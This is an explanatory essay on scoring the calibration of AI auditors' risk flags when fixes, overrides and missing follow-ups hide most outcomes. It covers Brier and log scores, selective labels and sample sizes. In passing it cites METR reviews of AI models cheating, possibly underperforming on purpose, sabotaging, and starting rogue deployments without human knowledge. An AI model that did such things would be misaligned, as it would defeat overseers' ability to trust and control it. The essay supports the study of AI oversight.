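# Scoring the Calibration of AI Auditors When Most Flagged Risks Never Resolve

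## What an AI auditor's flag claims and why most flags get no outcome

An AI auditor examines an AI system, its outputs or its developer's practices, and reports the risks. The auditor may be a person, an organisation or another AI system. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access and also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. In one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

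An auditor may attach a probability to each risk. The auditor is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the risks come true, so that about 20% of the risks put at 20% do. Checking this requires many outcomes. Weather forecasters get one every day, but AI auditors get very few, partly because of what they claim and partly because of what happens afterward.

### From evidence to outcome

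Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chat assistant on its website. An auditor asks the assistant 500 questions about medicines, and eight of its answers recommend an adult dose of a painkiller for a small child. Based on this evidence, she writes a flag, which is a statement that a specific risk exists. She writes that if the chain launches the assistant unchanged, there is a 20% chance that a child will overdose within a year because a parent followed its advice. Her flag has a probability, a deadline and a condition, but most real flags lack at least one of these.

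The chain then decides. If it sends every question about children's doses to a human pharmacist instead, it has heeded the flag. If it launches the assistant as it is, that is an override. A year later someone asks the hospitals and poisons centres, applies the criteria that the auditor fixed at the start, and records that the harm happened or did not happen. This last step is the flag's resolution. (One resolved flag is weak evidence about the auditor, since a 20% risk fails to come true four times out of five. She needs many of them.)

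The 20% applies only if the chain launches the assistant unchanged. In statistical terms, the assistant has two potential outcomes, one for each way the chain might launch it. Let $Y_0$ be 1 if a child suffers an overdose within a year of an unchanged launch, and 0 if not. Let $Y_1$ be the same for a launch with the pharmacists in place. The auditor claimed that $P(Y_0=1)=0.2$ and made no claim about $Y_1$. The chain can launch only one way, so nobody will ever see both values.

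If the chain brings in the pharmacists and the year passes without an overdose, then $Y_1=0$, but $Y_0$ could have been 0 or 1. Someone who tells the auditor "you warned us and nothing happened" is using $Y_1$ to judge a forecast of $Y_0$. An auditor who takes credit for saving a child has no better evidence, because nobody saw what would have happened without the pharmacists. If she had also given a probability of an overdose with the pharmacists in place, say 2%, one of her two forecasts could have been checked whichever decision the chain made.

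### Five ways to end without an outcome

The best reason for a flag to get no outcome is that the developer fixes the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions that British and American government testers found safety issues in AI models, which the developers then addressed before release. The outcomes of releasing those models unfixed are missing, because the public never used them in that state. If the pharmacy chain instead launches the assistant unchanged and repairs it after three months, it learns whether an overdose happened in those three months, but not what would have happened later. Such an outcome is censored, meaning it is only partly known.

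Flags are easier to score when the developer records which advice it took. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make its open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Those recommendations concerned method and did not include probabilities. Similar records for risk flags would show which flags led to changes, and therefore which forecasts about the unchanged system could still be tested.

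Often the deadline has not passed. The pharmacy's assistant has run for five months and no child has come to harm, but seven months remain, so this outcome too is censored. Auditors already use such incomplete outcomes as evidence. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are decent evidence against harm that comes fast, but much weaker evidence against sabotage, which Anthropic defines as misaligned action that contributes to *later* catastrophes.

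Harm can also occur without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, retells a case in which it could have. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier that should have caught dangerous biological requests did not run on one of Anthropic's data pipelines, which carried about 133 million conversations from some 50,000 people. The switch that turned off blocking also turned off logging. When Anthropic found out, it had a Claude model scan the stored conversations, and staff read 62 of the most worrying. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

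Without the stored conversations the outcome would have been missing. Worse, somebody might have entered "did not happen" because no alarm had rung. How much a silence is worth depends on the chance $d$ that harm, if it occurred, would come to light. If the prior probability of harm is $p$, then after a silent year it is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

With $p=0.2$ and $d=0.9$, a quiet year lowers the probability from 20% to about 2.4%. With $d=0.2$, it lowers the probability only to about 17%.

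Some claims are too vague for any outcome to settle. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", and expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months". It did not specify how many months or how large an increase. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would provide a comparison, but without a threshold neither that comparison nor any later observation can settle the claim.

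Finally, the system may be gone before the deadline. If the pharmacy chain changes supplier after four months, the flag on the old assistant has a censored outcome, with four months observed. If the change comes before the launch, the outcome is missing. Frontier models are replaced often enough to make this routine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models from the same company, but does not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A model's tools, filters and instructions can also change while its name stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. That is sensible for the people who rely on the audit, but it cuts short the observation a grader needs.

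### Flaw, harm and argument

So far the outcome has meant harm, but a grader can also judge an auditor on whether the flaw exists, which here means whether the assistant gives adult doses for children. Anyone with access can check this in an afternoon by asking the 500 questions again. Finding out whether the flaw injures a child, by contrast, takes a year and requires an override. If the chain has written a memo arguing that its assistant is safe, the grader can also ask whether the memo supports its conclusion, regardless of what happens to any child.

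*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report on sabotage by its models, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers rated the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis for each major claim, and separately stated whether they agreed with it. They found significant issues with both the information and the analysis behind the central claim about Claude Opus 4, but judged that neither changed the conclusion and agreed with the claim.

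An earlier version of that review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3. Much of the difference came from Anthropic revising its own report in response to the flags. Anyone who has the old draft of the report can still check whether METR was right about it. A flag about a flaw can therefore be checked even after the flaw is fixed, whereas a fix would leave a flag about harm without an outcome.

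METR's May 2026 review shows how far the grades can diverge. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that anyone with the responses can confirm. It also objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted from its own earlier research that such surveys seldom produce calibrated answers. METR judged the evidence inadequate to establish Anthropic's conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on this evidence alone.

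METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This is a reasonable way to form a belief, but it complicates the grading. METR had already counted the absence of reports up to May as evidence for its verdict, so that absence can't also be used to confirm it. Only later months can test the verdict, and only to the extent that automation inside a company would become public.

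### Verdicts without numbers

METR's latest verdict on the same danger came in November 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of that July were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Put beside the earlier verdicts, the vocabulary looks like this:

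| Review | Subject | METR's wording |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "low" in the summary, "very low" for internal use of Opus 4 |
| METR, March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| METR, February to March 2026 | Rogue deployments at four companies | "plausibly" possible on a small scale |
| METR, May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low", on inadequate evidence from Anthropic |
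| METR, November 2026 | Automated research by Anthropic's July models | "low", with a threshold "plausibly" crossed |

None of these phrases can be scored. If no catastrophe follows, that outcome is consistent with reading "very low" as one chance in twenty or as one in a hundred thousand. If a catastrophe does follow, METR can fairly point out that it said "not negligible". A grader could pick a number on METR's behalf, but the score would then evaluate the grader's number. "Plausible" is even vaguer, since people use it for chances of one in ten and of two in three.

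Verbal risk ratings become even less precise when they are multiplied together. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, reconstructs the argument in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic divides naturally arising misalignment risk into three types and treats each as a product of three factors. It describes most of the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", and the post found no stated level for one of them. If two readers interpret each word tenfold differently, their estimates of a product of three can differ a thousandfold. In the same report, Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says the company allowed that the evidence could still support "very low". People outside Anthropic cannot tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

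METR gives numbers when it measures something. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) relays METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Better data could later show that the true figure lay outside that range. But outsiders cannot retrace the judgment behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative for those conclusions.

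### How the auditing proposal would check auditors

A word like "low" also hides how hard the auditor looked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR's November review drew on extensive non-public data. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state this difference openly, and propose four AI Assurance Levels:

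- Level 1 is an audit of one system, typically over a few weeks, which relies heavily on what the company says.
- Level 2 takes months. The auditors interview staff, read internal documents and reproduce a sample of the company's tests.
- Level 3 lasts for years and gives the auditors authority to examine anything.
- Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even against a company that is trying to deceive.

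A level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how likely harm is. An auditor could in principle be highly confident that a risk is 30%. The paper's example of an overall conclusion, agreement that "the risk posed by their models is currently low", has the same defect as METR's verdicts. Its example for level 2 is better. In that example, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure, and a second auditor could check both claims.

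Such second looks are central to the proposal's recommendations on auditor quality. Brundage and colleagues want audits that another team could reproduce, and measurements of whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They recommend accreditation, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw it, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body might have a separate team repeat an audit with equal access. They also favour registering the questions, measures and success criteria before the results are in, which is the recommendation closest to what a scorer would need.

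The proposal's eight recommendations don't include a track record that compares an auditor's past probabilities with what later happened. Agreement between auditors can't replace one, because two accredited teams could follow the same sound procedure, read the same evidence and confirm each other's work while both assigning a 2% probability to each risk in a class where one in five comes true.

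## Scoring probabilities, and the error of scoring only the flags that resolved

Enough outcomes would show that the two teams that put 2% on their risks were far too low, since one in five of those risks comes true. To turn outcomes into a grade, the grader needs a scoring rule, a formula that takes a stated probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm) and returns a number. The choice of formula matters because under many of them an auditor gets a better grade by stating a probability she doesn't believe.

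Absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, is one of these. A flag at 20% has an error of 0.8 if the harm happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the pharmacy chain's auditor believes that the risk of an overdose is 20% and says so, her expected error is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If she says 0%, it is only 0.2, so an auditor who wanted a good score would report 0% instead of 20%. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include the general result as an exercise. Under absolute error, the best report is 0% for any belief below 50% and 100% for any belief above it.

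### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score squares the distance. If the auditor states $q$ and the outcome is $y$, her score is $(q-y)^2$, and lower is better. Suppose she believes that the probability is $p$. Then she expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The probability $q$ that she states doesn't affect $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero if she states her true belief and positive otherwise, so honesty gives her the lowest expected score. This makes the Brier score *proper*. It is also *strictly proper*, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines to mean that no other report ties with the honest one. The pharmacy auditor, who believes the risk is 20%, expects a score of 0.16 if she states 20%, 0.1825 if she states 5%, and 0.32 if she states 60%.

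The logarithmic score is $-\ln q$ if the harm happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. It too is strictly proper. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, identify the expected cost of misstating a belief as the Kullback–Leibler discrepancy, which for a yes-or-no event is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and this is zero only at $q=p$. The log score has a neat interpretation. If the flags are independent, an auditor's total is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole record of outcomes. When two auditors' totals differ by 2.3, the better one gave what happened about ten times the probability that the other did.

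Both rules are in everyday use. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score. (Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, which is worth checking before comparing published scores.)

Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a "parimutuel gambling score", under which forecasters bet against one another and win by putting more probability than the average bettor on what happens. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that this score is improper whenever three or more forecasts compete. It also fails when researchers score each forecast against a common reference and then compare the results. In one calculation, the true probability of an earthquake was 0.1% in each of 10,000 regions, and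 the reference forecast was five times that. The score ranked a forecast of one third of the true probability above the correct forecast 33% of the time, and almost never ranked the correct forecast higher.

### Why calibration alone is not skill

An auditor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose that 15% of all flagged risks come true, and an auditor assigns each one a probability of 15%. Her probabilities match the frequency exactly, but the company can't use them to decide which risks to fix first.

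The Brier score penalises this, and a standard decomposition shows where the penalty comes from. Group the flags by stated probability. Let $z_j$ be the probability in group $j$, $n_j$ the number of flags in it, $f_j$ the share of them that came true, and $\bar y$ the share that came true overall. For $n$ flags in total, the mean Brier score is exactly

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j n_j(f_j-z_j)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j n_j(f_j-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

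Miscalibration is the gap between what the auditor said and what happened in each group. Discrimination is how much the outcomes differed between groups, and it enters with a minus sign because it improves the score. Base-rate uncertainty, which the auditor can't affect, is the score of someone who always states the base rate $\bar y$, because she has no miscalibration and no discrimination. Skill is the proportion by which an auditor improves on that score: $1-\frac{\text{her score}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$.

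A real forecast can have the opposite problem, being informative but poorly calibrated. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) decomposes the scores of day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. Forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system the paper calls world-leading, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast at the observed base rate. Yet they separated wet days from dry ones better than a forecast built from past rainfall records did (discrimination of 0.044 against 0.032). They scored worse than the constant forecast because of their miscalibration (0.066), which a user with enough past data can largely correct. The same correction can't help the auditor who says 15% every time, because identical forecasts contain no information for telling one case from another.

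Pursuing better calibration can even destroy information. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that sorts their probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the frequency observed in its bin. On average across seven models tested on a standard set of images, the method cut miscalibration, measured one image class at a time, to about a seventh of its original level. It also more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 95% to 89%. In an earlier study that compared methods by calibration error alone, this method had performed best.

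Measured calibration also depends on how flags are grouped. If an auditor states 17.3% once and 18.1% once, each group holds a single flag, whose frequency can only be 0 or 1, so even a perfect auditor looks badly miscalibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this problem persists however large the sample grows. Pooling nearby probabilities into bins helps, but the result can then depend on where the grader sets the boundaries. For one of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different calibration plots from 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically. The simplest remedy for an AI auditor is probably to allow it only a few probabilities.

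### A ledger of 1,000 flags

A fictional auditor has raised 1,000 flags on a company's AI systems. Each flag gives a 5%, 20% or 60% probability that harm will follow within a year if the company leaves the system unchanged. The company responded to 340 flags by fixing the system and overrode the other 660. It checked what happened after only 390 of the overridden flags.

| Stated probability | Flags | Outcome known | Harms among known | Fixed | Overridden, never followed up |
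|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 300 | 15 | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 300 | 80 | 8 | 150 | 70 |
| 60% | 100 | 10 | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 390 | 25 | 340 | 270 |

The obvious approach is to score only the 390 flags whose outcomes are known. The squared errors total 14.25 for the flags at 5%, 8.00 for those at 20% and 3.20 for those at 60%, which gives a Brier score of 0.0653 when divided by 390. Harm followed 25 of the 390 flags, or 6.4%, and a constant forecast of 6.4% would have scored 0.0600. The auditor's skill is therefore about −9%, so the company would apparently have done better to ignore her numbers and assume 6.4% for every flag.

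The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because nobody knew the 6.4% beforehand, but the auditor's miscalibration is the bigger problem. The decomposition gives miscalibration of 0.0062, discrimination of 0.0009 and uncertainty of 0.0600. Exactly 5% of the flags at 5% came true, so all of the miscalibration comes from the higher bands. Two thirds of it comes from ten flags at 60%, of which two came true. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the known cases were a random draw from a calibrated auditor's flags, the probability of eight or fewer harms out of 80 at 20% would be about 1.3%, and that of two or fewer out of ten at 60% would be about 1.2%.

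They are unlikely to be a random draw, though. The company fixed 90 of the 100 flags at 60% and left ten alone, presumably because its engineers had some reason to think those ten less dangerous. Suppose that she is in fact perfectly calibrated. The harms would then fall like this, where a hidden harm is one that followed an override unnoticed, or would have happened if the company hadn't fixed the system:

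| Stated probability | Harms among known | Harms among hidden | Harms among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 of 300 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| 20% | 8 of 80 (10%) | 52 of 220 (24%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| 60% | 2 of 10 (20%) | 58 of 90 (64%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The figures in this table are plausible. In the 20% band, for instance, the 70 overrides that nobody followed up could have led to harm at the same 10% rate as the 80 that were followed up, which would make seven harms. The remaining 45 harms would then belong to the 150 systems that the company fixed, a rate of 30%. This requires only that the engineers can tell a 10% risk from a 30% risk when the auditor has assigned 20% to both.

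Over all 1,000 flags this auditor would score 0.1005. Harm would follow 15% of them, so a constant forecast would score 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and her skill would be 21%. Her miscalibration would be zero and her discrimination 0.0270, thirty times what the known cases showed. (Her score of 0.1005 is higher than the naive 0.0653, and so looks worse. But rarer harms make for lower Brier scores whoever does the forecasting, which is why a raw score means little without the constant forecast beside it.)

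The same 390 outcomes are also consistent with a bad auditor. If the hidden flags in each band had come true only as often as the known ones, harm would have followed 80 of the 1,000 flags and her skill would be −23%. More flags of the same kind would not settle whether she is good or bad. The corrections for hidden outcomes need some information or assumption about the flags that the company fixed or forgot. A different scoring rule does not help either. Under the log score, she still does worse than the constant forecast on the known cases (0.248 against 0.238) and better on the full ledger if she is calibrated (0.337 against 0.423).

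### The forecaster's dilemma

The company's decisions hid most of the ledger's outcomes. Outcomes can also determine what gets scored, because people tend to look up an old audit only after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake as an example. It killed 309 people, and an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting one is a good strategy.

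If the grader scores only the flags that harm followed, each Brier penalty is $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the reported probability, so the auditor scores best by reporting 100% whatever it believes. On the 25 known harms, an alarmist who puts 90% on every flag scores 0.01 and the ledger's auditor scores 0.76 (lower is better). On all 390 known outcomes, the alarmist scores 0.76 and the auditor scores 0.065.

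Lerch and colleagues show the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 draws of a random quantity. An honest forecaster predicted the true mean behind each draw. An "extremist" also knew the mean but added 2.5 to it, which is two and a half standard deviations of the quantity being forecast. Over all draws, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

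Giving disasters extra weight is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose the grader scores every flag but counts those that ended in harm ten times. An auditor who believes the risk is $p$ then gets the best expected score by stating $10p/(10p+1-p)$, so a belief of 5% becomes a stated 34%. Lerch and colleagues cite a general proof that weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper. A grader who cares more about some harms can still weight the flags by severity if someone other than the auditor sets the weights before the outcomes are known.

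A grader can safely group the flags by the probability the auditor stated and count how many in each group came true. Grouping them by outcome and then comparing the stated probabilities is misleading even for a perfect auditor. In the calibrated version of the ledger, all three of her probabilities were exactly right, yet she appears to have underestimated the risks that came true because she gave them an average probability of only 33%. Raising her probabilities to lift that average would have made them wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) makes the same point with grocery sales. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales. Likewise, if a grader looks only at flags that did not come true, all their probabilities seem too high.

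Even a careful record can end up selecting flags by outcome. Of the ledger's 600 flags at 5%, the company overrode 200 and never followed them up. If the 5% estimates were accurate, about ten of those 200 led to harm. Suppose all ten harms are eventually reported in the news and someone adds them to the record, but leaves out the 190 harmless cases because nobody reported on them. The record would then show 25 harms in 310 flags for the 5% band, or 8%, and an auditor who was exactly right would appear to have understated the risk. The company should investigate all 200, or a sample chosen without regard to outcome.

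### How many outcomes a rare harm needs

Even with every outcome in hand, rare harms make for slow grading. Suppose that an auditor puts 5% on a class of risks and the grader wants to know whether the truth might be 10%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of cases needed to tell a proportion $p_0$ from another proportion $p_1$. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the standard deviations of a single yes-or-no outcome under each proportion, so that $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. With the usual settings, the grader wrongly faults an accurate auditor 5% of the time and catches the error 80% of the time. The number of flags must then be at least

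$$\left(\frac{1.96\,s_0+0.84\,s_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$ The results for an auditor who understates the risk by half are:

| Auditor states | Truth to detect | Resolved flags needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 185 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | about 990,000 |

An optional correction in the handbook raises the first two figures to about 205 and 10,900. In each row, the grader expects nine or ten harms if the auditor is right and about twice as many if she isn't. Nearly all the information comes from the harms, and the grader needs many more flags to collect enough of them as they get rarer.

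The ledger has 300 known outcomes at 5%, which is enough for this test. It has only 80 at 20%, too few to tell 20% from 10%, which takes about 108. These figures assume the flags are independent. If an auditor raises 185 flags about one chatbot, a single bad update could make many of them come true together, so she may have far fewer than 185 separate tests of her judgment.

Nobody will see 9,900 resolved flags about catastrophic risks from frontier models, let alone 990,000. If METR had attached "one in a hundred thousand" to its "very low" verdict, the verdict would have been clearer and more useful, but no track record of such verdicts could confirm the number. An auditor's record can realistically test her only on smaller, more common harms, and skill at judging those may not carry over to catastrophes. Serafini and colleagues recommend checking, before any outcomes arrive, whether the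 expected data could separate the competing forecasts. This check takes an auditing programme a few minutes and may save it years of collecting scores that can't tell auditors apart.

### Very small probabilities

The Brier and log scores treat common risks similarly but part ways near zero. Here is what an auditor pays when harm follows a flag that she had thought unlikely:

| Stated probability | Brier score if harm follows | Log score if harm follows |
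|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.9980 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, an auditor who called a disaster impossible does hardly worse than one who gave it 1%. Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this disqualifies the score. If the true probability is one in 1,000, Jewson regards a forecast of zero as a failure and a forecast of one in 400 as a reasonably good attempt, but zero gets the better expected Brier score. Serafini and colleagues state the general rule that, when the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero beats any forecast of more than twice the truth. The Brier score is still proper, since the honest report beats both, so the dispute is about which of two wrong forecasts is worse.

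The choice of scoring rule depends on how the forecast will be used. A company that can remove a risk at a cost of $c$, where the harm would cost 1, should act if the probability is above $c$. A bad forecast hurts the company only if it falls on the wrong side of $c$. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that every proper score is a mixture of elementary scores, which for yes-or-no events correspond to thresholds like $c$. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally, so those below 1% get only a hundredth of the total weight. The log score weights each threshold by $1/(c(1-c))$, which puts about as much weight between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. If the harm would be catastrophic and the fix is cheap, the sensible threshold is very low, so the log score is the better match.

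Under the log score, a single harm after a forecast of zero makes an auditor's average infinitely bad, and no later forecast can repair it. That may be fair if she really said zero, but not if a clerk entered the wrong outcome, which somebody will do in a large record. Dawid and Musio describe a related weakness in statistical estimation, where a single contaminated observation can have unlimited influence on estimates fitted with the log score, while the Brier score meets their condition for keeping that influence bounded. For a ledger with probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60%, the Brier score is adequate and easier to explain. For flags about rare catastrophes, the log score seems preferable, with a ban on stating 0 or 100% and a second look at any entry that moves the average a lot. The grader should choose between the scores before seeing the outcomes, since they can rank the same auditors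 differently.

The choice between the log score and the Brier score matters less than the shortage of harms. Serafini and colleagues considered a grader comparing a correct forecast of 0.1% with a forecast a third as large, who prefers one only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. They calculated that, with 10,000 outcomes, the grader would identify the better forecast 30% of the time using the log score and 21% using the Brier score. In nearly all the remaining cases, the grader could not choose between them.

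## Estimating calibration when decisions hide the outcomes

A grader with too few harms can wait for more, but waiting won't fill in the outcomes missing from the ledger of 1,000 flags, because the company's own decisions caused those gaps.

This is the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) explain it with bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. Anyone comparing an algorithm with the judges therefore has outcomes only for the defendants the judges released. Overriding a flag corresponds to releasing a defendant, and fixing the flagged risk corresponds to detaining one. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes the same difficulty in testing AI systems for jobs that humans do now, since the test data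 come from the decisions the system is meant to improve.

### Reviewers who override at different rates

Some judges release more people than others, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference in a method they call contraction. To apply it to audits, suppose a company randomly assigns 100 flags each to two reviewers, Alice and Bob, who decide what to do about them. Alice overrides 80 and Bob overrides 50. The company follows up every override and finds 16 harms among Alice's and 9 among Bob's.

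The grader takes Alice's 80 overrides and removes the 30 to which the auditor gave the highest probabilities, as if Alice had fixed those too. That leaves 50 overrides, as many as Bob had. If four of those 50 ended in harm, fixing flags in the auditor's order would have left four harms, compared with nine under Bob's judgment.

The grader removes only flags whose outcomes are known, so nobody has to guess a hidden outcome. Bob may have had private reasons for his choices, but any benefit from them is already reflected in his nine harms. Alice's 20 fixes help the auditor somewhat, because they stay in place however the auditor rated those flags. The assignment must be random, because if Alice handled internal tools and Bob handled medical products, we could learn nothing about the auditor by comparing their harms.

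A bigger limitation for calibration is that contraction uses only the order of the auditor's probabilities. If she had halved all of them, contraction would have removed the same 30 flags and given the same result. It can show that she discriminates better than Bob, but not that the risks she puts at 20% occur 20% of the time.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and use the differences between decision-makers more formally. They treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrument, which affects whether an outcome is observed but not the outcome itself. A grader could take all the flags at 20% and see how the harm rate changes between reviewers who override few of them and reviewers who override many. A reviewer who overrode every flag would reveal the true rate. One who overrides 95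 out of 100 comes close. If 18 of the 95 end in harm, the rate for all 100 must be between 18% and 23%. Few companies will have such a reviewer for their most alarming flags, and overriding those flags just to collect data would be risky.

### Weighting the known outcomes

If only one person decides, the grader can turn to the recorded reasons for the decisions. Suppose the ledger shows which of the flags at 60% concerned a system that already had some safeguard, such as a human who checks its output:

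| Flags at 60% | Flags | Overridden | Harms | Weight of each known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in place | 40 | 8 | 1 | 40/8 = 5 |
| No safeguard | 60 | 2 | 1 | 60/2 = 30 |

The company was much readier to override a flag when a safeguard existed. Eight of the ten known outcomes therefore come from the safer kind of flag, which makes up only 40% of the band. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by letting each known outcome stand in for the hidden ones of its kind. If $\pi_i$ is the share of flags like flag $i$ whose outcomes are known, and $y_i$ is the outcome of flag $i$, the estimated rate is

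$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{known}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}=\frac{5+30}{100}=35\%.$$

The naive rate was 2 out of 10, or 20%. The grader can weight the squared errors in the same way, which lowers the band's Brier score from 0.32 to 0.29. The score would be 0.24 if 60% were exactly right, so the auditor still looks overconfident, though less so.

Most of that 35% comes from one harm. If neither of the two overrides without a safeguard had led to harm, the estimate would be 5%, and if both had, it would be 65%. A 95% confidence interval for a rate based on one harm in two cases runs from about 1% to 99%. A common rule of thumb, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, makes the ten outcomes equivalent to only five equally weighted ones. The method removes a bias but adds noise, and with so few overrides it adds a lot.

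The weighted estimate may also still be biased. Suppose the managers overrode those two flags because they knew the features would reach only a few dozen employees, and nobody recorded this. The two outcomes would then be weak evidence about features meant for the public. The estimate implies that 33 of the 90 fixed flags would have come true, whereas the figure would be 58 if the auditor were calibrated. Unrecorded reasons like this could account for the difference.

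*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading when they ignore unrecorded reasons for decisions, and lists several methods that assume there are none. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single estimate only under two conditions. The recorded facts must explain which outcomes are missing, and every kind of case must have a real chance of having a known outcome. If the decision-maker saw more than the record shows, the paper gives only a range.

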